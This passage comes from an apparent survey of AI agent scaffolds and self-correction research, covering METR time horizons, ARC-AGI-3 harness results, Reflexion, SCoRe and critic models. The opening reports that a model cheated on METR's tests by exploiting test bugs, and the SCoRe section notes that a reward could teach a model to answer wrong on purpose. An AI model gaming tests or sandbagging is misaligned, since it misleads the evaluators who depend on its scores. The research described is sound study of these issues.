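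METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached at least 16 hours and that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited so many bugs in the tests that its estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counts the cheating.

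A 50% success rate is also low for a worker. On METR's older task set, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In the formula, this corresponds to a β of about 0.58, which means the success rate falls very gradually as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon probably matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended.

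METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score. Real work is messier, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on it are far shorter. Using company data, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. These figures are more consistent than they might seem, because a system with a 50% horizon of two or three hours and an 80% horizon of around 16 minutes has roughly the same gap between the two as Opus 4.5. Naam therefore has good reason to doubt the length of the horizons, but OpenAI's agents were still improving quickly on real tasks.

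On 20 November 2026 METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. AutoGPT's users in 2023 hoped it would choose sensible next steps toward a vague goal, which is closer to this kind of task than to fixing a bug.

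### A better scaffold around the same model

The reverse experiment keeps the model and changes the scaffold. In February 2026, METR (2026) tested whether its plain scaffolds were limiting models' performance by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds is a simple ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one model call generates advice, several generate possible actions, and several more rate those actions. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

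METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The test may be a little unfair to Claude Code and Codex, since their developers designed them for use with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

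ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, produced a very different result in September 2026. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses, or scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but any private reasoning it leaves out of them is lost by the next request. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version.

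| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Neither harness includes rules or hints about the games. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper, so a larger budget can't explain the gain. Astra needed fewer tokens because it did not have to keep repeating earlier reasoning.

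OpenAI had described the same problem with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official July harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize itself published both of Astra's scores.

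Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that both the model and the harness differ between those scores. In the Standard harness, the newer model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points. Changing the harness at the same reasoning effort then added about 36 points, which left little room for further gains. The better memory helped Sol far less, and it still scored below 40% on the public games.

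METR's result and ARC Prize's are compatible if a scaffold matters most when it discards information the model needs. METR's simple loops probably kept enough of the history that more elaborate products had little missing information to restore. The Standard harness made the model rebuild much of its understanding on each move. AutoGPT's early users had a milder version of this problem, with a small context window and a memory that retrieved notes by similarity.

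Other teams report that custom scaffolds also raise the score. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a machine-written summary of an August TechCrunch article, reports that Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to 100% in an Nvidia harness with managed memory and a supervisor. This evidence is weak because the summary omits which games were used and the cost.

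ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can execute its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, then used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools. In 2023 Richards had to write AutoGPT's tools and memory by hand, but Astra wrote part of its own scaffold.

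## How Reflexion learns from its own failures

In Reflexion, the model writes a critique after a failed attempt, and the critique is added to the prompt for the next one. AutoGPT's prompt instead requires a criticism on every turn, before there is any evidence of whether the turn helped.

Reflexion leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which Su and colleagues used to train Orchestrator-8B, adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Shinn and colleagues call their method "verbal" reinforcement because it uses text in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Deleting the notes therefore removes the improvement.

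### The algorithm

One run goes through these steps:

1. The actor attempts the task. The attempt, τ, is the full record of its thoughts, its actions and their results.
2. The evaluator turns the attempt into a score, r = M(τ), which is often just pass or fail.
3. If the attempt passes, the run ends and the system submits it.
4. If the attempt fails, the self-reflection model reads it along with the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note.
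5. The scaffold adds the note to the memory, which holds one to three notes, and drops the oldest if there are too many. It then resets the task and returns to step 1, unless the run has used up its attempts.

In symbols, attempt number t is a sample

yₜ ~ p_θ(· | x, mₜ),

where x is the task, mₜ is the set of notes in memory and θ stands for the model's weights. Only m has a subscript t, because only the notes change between attempts.

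Reflexion uses a written note as well as a score because a score contains so little information. If an agent fails after 30 actions, "fail" doesn't show which action was the mistake, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The self-reflection model writes a guess at the mistake and suggests what to do instead. The guess may be wrong, but a person can read it because it is in plain language, and Shinn and colleagues suggest this could help with oversight.

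The evaluator determines whether the actor tries again or stops. If it accepts a bad answer, the loop ends with that answer, and if it rejects a good one, the actor may make it worse on the next attempt.

### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, from the household game AlfWorld, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first trial, it plans to find a mug and then a lamp. It searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the game lists both a mug and a desk lamp. It picks up the mug, but then writes that it needs to find a lamp and goes to desk 2, which has none. There it writes that it has found a lamp and enters `use desklamp 1` twice. Nothing happens either time, and the trial fails.

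The model then writes a note that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that the next trial should start there. On the second trial, the agent goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds in three actions.

The note's diagnosis looks wrong. The agent took the mug first on the second trial too, so the order can't have been the problem. The agent had overlooked the lamp. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, because the game puts everything back in the same place for each trial. The agent had learned where the lamp was in this room, which would not help it find one in another room.

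### Results and where the feedback came from

The table shows the main results from 2023, as percentages of tasks solved. All but the last row use OpenAI models. The AlfWorld baseline follows from the 22-point gain reported in the paper.

| Task | Feedback between attempts | Baseline | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, 134 games | Hand-written rule | about 75 | 97.0 |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 with search | Comparison with the true answer | 39 | 51 |
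| HumanEval, Python | Self-written tests | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| LeetCode Hard, 40 Python problems | Self-written tests | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| MBPP, Rust | Self-written tests | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| MBPP, Python | Self-written tests | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| HumanEval, Python, with starchat-beta | Self-written tests | 26 | 26 |

In AlfWorld, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games (97%) within 12 trials. The game only reports when a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule to detect failure. A trial fails if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or takes more than 30 actions. The baseline agent could also start over under this rule, which makes it a fairer baseline than a single attempt, but it had no notes and stopped improving after six or seven trials. A game counts as completed if any of the 12 trials succeeded, so the 97% isn't comparable with AutoGPT's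 single-run AlfWorld scores.

On HotPotQA, the scaffold checked whether each answer matched the true one and passed the result to the model. All three OpenAI models tested improved, by 12 to 25 points. In the baseline runs, retrying without notes solved none of the questions the model had failed the first time. Some of Reflexion's gain came from seeing the previous attempt. In a separate test, Shinn and colleagues put that attempt in the prompt with and without a written reflection, and the reflection added eight points.

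A user with a real question has no correct answer to check the model's against, and telling the model it is wrong can reveal a lot about the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The model first counted six bands for Craig and seven for Doherty, and answered Doherty. Told this was wrong, it counted seven for each and answered Craig, the expected answer. With only two candidates, the feedback had ruled out Doherty, and the tied count did not support choosing Craig.

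HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, each with hidden tests that decide whether a solution is correct. On this benchmark, Reflexion had no access to the true answers. GPT-4 wrote its own tests, and the scaffold discarded any that were not valid code and used up to six of the rest as the evaluator. The system submitted one solution per problem, so its score counts as pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single submission.

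Tests that the model writes itself are only partly outside feedback. Running the code shows whether it crashes and what it outputs, but the model also writes the expected outputs, which can be wrong if it misunderstands the problem. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes an ongoing dispute over whether a model can correct itself without any outside feedback.

### When the tests accept wrong code

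Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest number in a list, and the hidden tests expect 3 for the list 5, 5, 3. If the model assumes that duplicates count separately, it will write code that returns 5 and a test that expects 5. The code passes that test, so the loop stops and the system submits a wrong solution without reaching the reflection step.

Errors of this kind explain much of the poor result on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Shinn and colleagues measured how often the self-written tests gave the wrong verdict in Python:

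| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions per 100 that passed the self-written tests | 1.4 | 16.3 |
| Correct solutions per 100 that failed them | 40 | 59 |

Of 100 accepted solutions, then, about 16 were wrong on MBPP and only one or two on HumanEval. If the rates describe the final solutions, they also limit the score. Let a be the share of solutions that pass the self-written tests. On MBPP, the share of correct solutions is

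0.837a + 0.59(1 − a),

which can't exceed 83.7% even if every solution passes. GPT-4 got 80.1% with a single call, so the tests left less than four points of room for improvement. Reflexion's actual score of 77.1% corresponds to an a of about 0.73. Out of 100 problems, roughly 12 wrong solutions passed the tests and 11 wrong ones failed them. On HumanEval, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 98.6%.

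The tests also rejected many correct solutions. Shinn and colleagues consider this the less harmful error, because the model may identify the test as wrong and leave its code unchanged. That is plausible, but it depends on the model correctly judging whether the code or the test is wrong.

Reflexion failed differently on WebShop, the simulated store used in the AutoGPT experiments. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials on 100 shopping requests because the agent was not improving and its notes were not helpful. They attribute this to a lack of exploration. AlfWorld lists the objects and places the agent can try next, but in WebShop, an agent whose search finds nothing suitable has to think of a different search.

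Reflexion made no difference on HumanEval over eight runs with starchat-beta, an open model. Shinn and colleagues conclude that useful self-correction emerges only in stronger models. Strength can't just mean size, since newer small models also benefit. In *CoMem*, Shen, Shen and Yao (2026) ran Reflexion with Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters. Its score rose from 73.4% to 80.4% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval, and from 32.6% to 43.7% on the harder LiveCodeBench. But their baseline was a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from the retries.

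### Do the notes help, or only the tests?

Shinn and colleagues tried to separate the two by removing one part at a time. They tested GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust.

| Version | Self-written tests | Written reflection | Solved | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | No | 60% | 30 |
| Reflection only | No | Yes | 52% | 26 |
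| Tests only | Yes | No | 60% | 30 |
| Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 68% | 34 |

When the agent reflected without tests, it did worse than a single call to the model. It couldn't tell whether its code was already correct, so it kept revising and broke some solutions that worked. With tests but no reflection, the agent found errors, but its fixes did not address them. Shinn and colleagues take this as evidence that both parts are necessary, and that trial and error without reflection is ineffective on hard problems.

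The sample is too small for that conclusion. Reflexion solved only four more problems than the base model. Even if it solved all 30 problems the base model solved, plus four more, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. The eight-problem gap between reflection with and without tests is harder to explain by chance. But removing the tests removes both the information about what failed and the signal to stop, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also can't show whether the pattern holds for other models and languages.

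Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) give more reason for doubt in *AI Agents That Matter*. They ran Reflexion on HumanEval five times and compared it with much simpler methods. "Retry" calls the model up to five times, until its code passes the problem's example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the output more random on later attempts. Neither writes notes. The costs are for all 164 problems.

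| Method | GPT-4, June 2023 | Cost | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 86.5% | $2.94 | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 80.2% | $8.29 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Retry | 88.8% | $3.95 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 90.6% | $3.88 | 93.2% | $2.45 |

Reflexion scored lower than a single call to the same model and cost two to three times as much. Its five runs with GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 86.0% to 90.9%, so even on 164 problems a gap of a few points between single runs means little. GPT-4's baseline was also higher here, at 86.5% compared with 80.1% in the Reflexion paper, which left less room for the paper's 11-point gain. Shinn and colleagues had also left out the three problems without example tests, but that can't shift the score by more than about two points.

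The rerun does not isolate the effect of the notes, because the two methods used different tests. Reflexion relied on tests that the model wrote, while the other method used example tests, which seldom reject correct code because they come from the people who wrote the problems. A cleaner experiment would give both methods the same tests and budget. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether reflection helps, but suggest it might on harder programming tasks.

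Newer coding agents can also write tests, but their success seems to depend little on doing so. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and wrote new test files for 2.4% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files for 97.6%.

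Models may differ for many reasons, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of them, encouraging or discouraging new test files. The number of solved problems changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. These agents could also run the project's existing tests, which people had written. The test files the agents wrote contained more print commands than checks that a value was right. The agents seem to use tests largely to see what a program does, while Reflexion used them to decide when to stop.

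### Lessons that outlast the task

Reflexion's original design is still in use. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave an agent that controls household devices a memory of three notes. They report that the memory brought little benefit for its overhead when the agent controlled several devices at once, but showed some promise for recovering from failures such as outages.

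The notes help only with the task that produced them. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) points out that a mistake the agent fixes in one episode can therefore return in the next. It proposes instead a list of rules, drawn from human experts' comments, that the agent loads in every session. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a similar "playbook" of separate entries. The system adds each new lesson as an entry instead of rewriting the whole text, which helps preserve details.

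In *ReasoningBank* (2025), the agent judges whether it succeeded at each task, extracts lessons from the attempt, and carries them over to new tasks. On a set of simulated shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5 with lessons from successful attempts only, and 49.7 when it also had lessons from failures. The gain is modest, but it supports Reflexion's basic idea that failures contain useful information. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that an agent that judges its own attempts can store false lessons, which then affect later tasks.

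A model that writes notes only about its own failures on one task tends to repeat the same explanation. To address this, CoMem retrieves a success and a failure from similar tasks, and a specially trained copy of the model uses them to predict how the next attempt might go wrong. The solver receives this prediction before it starts. With Qwen3-4B on HumanEval+, CoMem scored 95.3%, compared with 80.4% for Reflexion. CoMem also gives unsolved problems an extra round, so a fairer comparison is with DoT-Bank, an earlier method that has the same extra round and scored 85.3%.

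Other researchers do use reflection to change the weights. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Re-ReST*, apply it only during training, because reliable feedback is often missing once an agent is in use. A second model corrects failed attempts, and the agent trains on the corrections that succeed. On AlfWorld, training a small Llama 2 model on its own successes raised its score from 8.9% to 37.3%, and adding the corrected failures raised it by another 14.1 points. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, train agents to recover from faulty tool results. They argue that a model reviewing its own attempt will usually accept a wrong tool result if it looks normal.

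Written advice can also do harm if nobody checks it. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a task. Three agents wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks, so unlike Reflexion's notes, these skills contained no lessons from failure. The agents' success rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills, while skills that people had selected raised their rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), a study of financial tasks, self-written skills made almost no difference. The SkillsBench figures need some caution because *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) found placeholder skills in four of the benchmark's tasks and two tasks whose grading favored agents with the supplied skills.

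*Skill∞* (2026) got much better results on SkillsBench by testing the skills its agent wrote. Its success rate was 60.7%, higher than with human-selected skills. The system revises a skill, runs the agent again, and confirms the fix only if the new run makes progress on the failure the revision was meant to correct.

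## Whether a model can correct itself without outside feedback

In its main experiments, Reflexion always relied on more than the model's opinion of its own work. If a model could find its mistakes without outside feedback, self-critique would work on almost any task, including essays and legal questions that nobody can write a test for. Researchers call this ability intrinsic self-correction and have argued since 2023 about whether models have it.

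### The case for self-critique

Self-Refine, a 2023 method, is one of the simplest forms of self-correction. A model writes a draft, gives feedback on it when prompted, and then uses that feedback to revise the draft. The last two steps repeat until the model finds nothing to fix or the loop reaches a limit. The method needs no training, tests or second model. Self-Refine reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over a single answer from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on tasks ranging from dialogue to mathematics.

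The usual explanation for how a model could recognize a good answer it failed to write is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In graph coloring, for example, the task is to color the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. Finding such a coloring can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each link. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubt that this argument applies to language models, because it concerns the number of steps an algorithm needs. If a model mostly retrieves something close to what it saw in training, the formal difficulty of a task may not predict how well the model does it.

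Some newer evidence supports the argument. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) tested eight models and used the judgments of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, as a stand-in for ground truth. Depending on the model, GPT-5.4 judged 16% to 99% of answers correct but agreed with 88% to 96% of critiques. A model that solves few problems can therefore still be a decent critic, at least by another model's standard. Models may still find it harder to catch their own mistakes than mistakes in general.

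### With and without the right answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction on school math problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion paper. The model answered, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the scaffold compared each answer with the true one and stopped once they matched. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

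| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no help | Up to two rounds, stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Every score rose when the scaffold had access to the correct answers and fell without them. The models corrected some mistakes. In one problem about party bags, GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18, then corrected the answer to $24 on review. But GPT-3.5 more often changed right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it toward one of those options.

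GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each of the first two tests, so its two-point drop on CommonSenseQA amounts to four questions. However, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also got worse, and Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on them without raising any score above that of the first answers.

A signal to stop inflates the score even if the model learns nothing. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

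1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = ½ and n = 3, the chance that at least one try is correct is 87.5%. The third try is no more likely to be correct than the first, but the system stops as soon as one succeeds. Without a signal that an answer is correct, the user has three answers and no way to tell which is right, and picking one at random succeeds half the time.

Process of elimination also helps, as it did in Reflexion's question about the two musicians. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Two blind guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of those and bring the score to 87.9%. The actual score was 89.7%, so elimination could explain nearly all of the gain.

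Self-Refine did not depend on true answers in this way, but Huang and colleagues found a different problem in one of its tasks, writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include every concept, while the feedback prompt asked which were missing. With these prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all of them, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. On this task, at least, much of the benefit of revision came from stating a requirement that the first prompt had left unclear.

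### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly and colleagues chose puzzles whose answers an ordinary program can check perfectly, and gave GPT-4 100 instances of each. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words disguised. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and the table gives the percentage solved.

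| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program gives right or wrong | Program names first error | 15 fresh tries, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4 did far worse at graph coloring when it checked its own work, even though colorings are easy to check. In a separate count, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. Checking its own work therefore led it to discard correct answers and often end with worse ones.

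In the last column, GPT-4 got the same prompt every time, with no record of earlier attempts, but kept most of the gain. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes largely from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. The retry formula predicts that 15 independent tries, each with a 16% chance of success, would solve 93% of the coloring problems. GPT-4 solved 40%, because it repeatedly failed on some problems.

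Blocksworld is an exception, since GPT-4 improved there by checking its own answers. It scored 87% when told the first error in its answer, compared with 60% when told only whether the answer was right. This fits the explanation in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) that models fail to find mistakes but can fix the ones they know about. Graph coloring fits it less well. The program told GPT-4 exactly which link broke the rule, but this helped no more than telling it only that the coloring was wrong.

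### When blind revision pays

Revision without outside feedback helps if it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy afterward is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r,

which is higher than a only if

(1 − a)r > as.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then revises its answers, correcting six of the 20 wrong ones (30%) and spoiling eight of the 80 right ones (10%). Its score falls to 78, even though it is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. On a harder test where it starts with 50 right, the same rates give 15 corrected answers and five spoiled ones, and the score rises to 60. At these rates, revision raises the score only if the model starts below 75%.

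The more accurate a model already is at a task, the smaller the share of its correct answers it can change to wrong ones before revision lowers its score. If revision stops whenever the answer matches the true one, s is zero, and revision cannot lower the score however poor the critiques are.

### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two of Google's Gemini models to revise their own answers. The training program uses the correct answers, but the finished model revises its answers without them.

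Their first attempts, which trained the model to imitate successful corrections, mostly failed. A model could learn to fix the mistakes in its training examples but not the new ones it made afterward. It could also learn to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. In one version, revision didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right answers wrong.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards correct second answers, with a penalty that keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so the gain has to come from the revision. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

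α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. A repair earns α, and spoiling a right answer costs α. This has an awkward side effect. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α in total, while two right answers earn only 2, so the bonus could in principle teach the model to get its first answer wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, a set of competition problems, where first-answer accuracy rose.

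The table gives percentages of all problems, so the second answer equals the first plus repairs minus spoiled answers.

| Test and method | First answer | Second answer | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
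| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

On MATH, the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. The share of answers it changed from right to wrong fell by 14.4 percentage points, while the share it changed from wrong to right rose by only 1.2 points. On the HumanEval programming problems, the share it changed from wrong to right nearly doubled.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with voting, allowing each method 32 solutions per math problem. Voting over 32 independent answers added 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers and revising each once added 10.5. This is much better evidence for self-correction than a comparison with a single answer, though they trained the model for only one round of revision.

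Current reasoning models can revise their work before they submit an answer. They first write out long reasoning, in which they can abandon one approach and try another. The benefit of this revision is hard to measure because there is no first answer to compare with, and longer reasoning also uses more tokens.

### Which claims from 2023 still hold

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave newer models one chance to revise, with no outside feedback. In one test, SAT, the model chooses true or false for each variable to make a logical formula true, and it can check its choices clause by clause. Another test uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which have no such check. Repairs and spoiled answers are again given as percentages of all questions.

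| Model | SAT, before and after | Repaired / spoiled | HLE, before and after | Repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 32.5 / 2.1 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 22.6 / 0.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
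| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

The Gemini Pro row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

On problems like SAT, all five models tested improved their answers without outside feedback and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The broad claim that models can't correct their reasoning without feedback is therefore out of date for such problems. GPT-4 could not correct itself this way on graph coloring, which, like SAT, is hard to solve and easy to check.

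On HLE, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose even though it changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. It had started with so many wrong answers that correcting about one in eight of them outweighed the losses. This meets the condition for useful revision, but it looks more like guessing again than finding a mistake. Only DeepSeek's and Flash Lite's gains on HLE were statistically significant. The 2023 finding that models are poor judges of their own reasoning therefore still seems right for hard questions whose answers are not easy to check.

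Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader set of reasoning tasks. Revision tended to help more on types of task whose answers two language models rated as easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). It helped little or did harm on tasks such as movie recommendation, which rated low on both ease of checking and need for reasoning. Gemini Pro usually gained less than the weaker models. Stav and colleagues suggest it may already correct itself while reasoning, but it also had fewer errors to fix.

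Huang and colleagues' demand that methods be compared using equal computation also still applies. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with the first answer, so a vote over several answers might have done as well. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* compared methods by computing time, though with Llama 3.1 70B, an older model. On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, Self-Refine consistently scored below a single step-by-step answer, which got 64.3%. A vote over ten answers got 68.7%.

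### The same model or another as critic

If models struggle to see their own mistakes, a developer can use a different model as a critic. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides good evidence that models tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in the same family. Critics from a different family accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a critic in another family.

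A critic that accepts its own mistakes might be just as lenient toward everyone else's. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this possibility with questions about medical images. Six models each judged the wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. A statistical analysis then separated each critic's general leniency from any extra leniency toward its own answers. General leniency did not fully explain why critics accepted their own mistakes. Shared blind spots and a familiar style of answer may both contribute.

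Not every model has this bias. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound, two of the models were better at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning. Some of the best judges overall were still noticeably worse at judging their own reasoning.

A separate critic must also be capable enough to find the errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check difficult mathematics, including their own. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, could not identify the errors in the stronger models' work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble finding Gemini's errors. When a strong model misses its own mistakes, the cause may therefore be partly that the mistakes are subtle, rather than self-bias alone.

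The most recent comparison gives only modest support for switching models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scored reviewers by F1, a measure that rewards finding real errors and penalizes false alarms. The three best setups all used a second model, and the top one scored 32.3%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary self-review. But its lead over another setup, which scored 28.6%, was not statistically significant. Two setups with a lightweight second model as the reviewer scored 24.0% and 27.0%, no better than self-review. The 8.3-point gap between the strong and lightweight reviewers is also statistically uncertain, but it suggests that developers should give priority to a critic's strength over whether it is a different model.

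## The case for teams of language models

A solver with a separate critic is already a small team. Supporters of larger teams give four main reasons for thinking that dividing the work can do more than catch mistakes.

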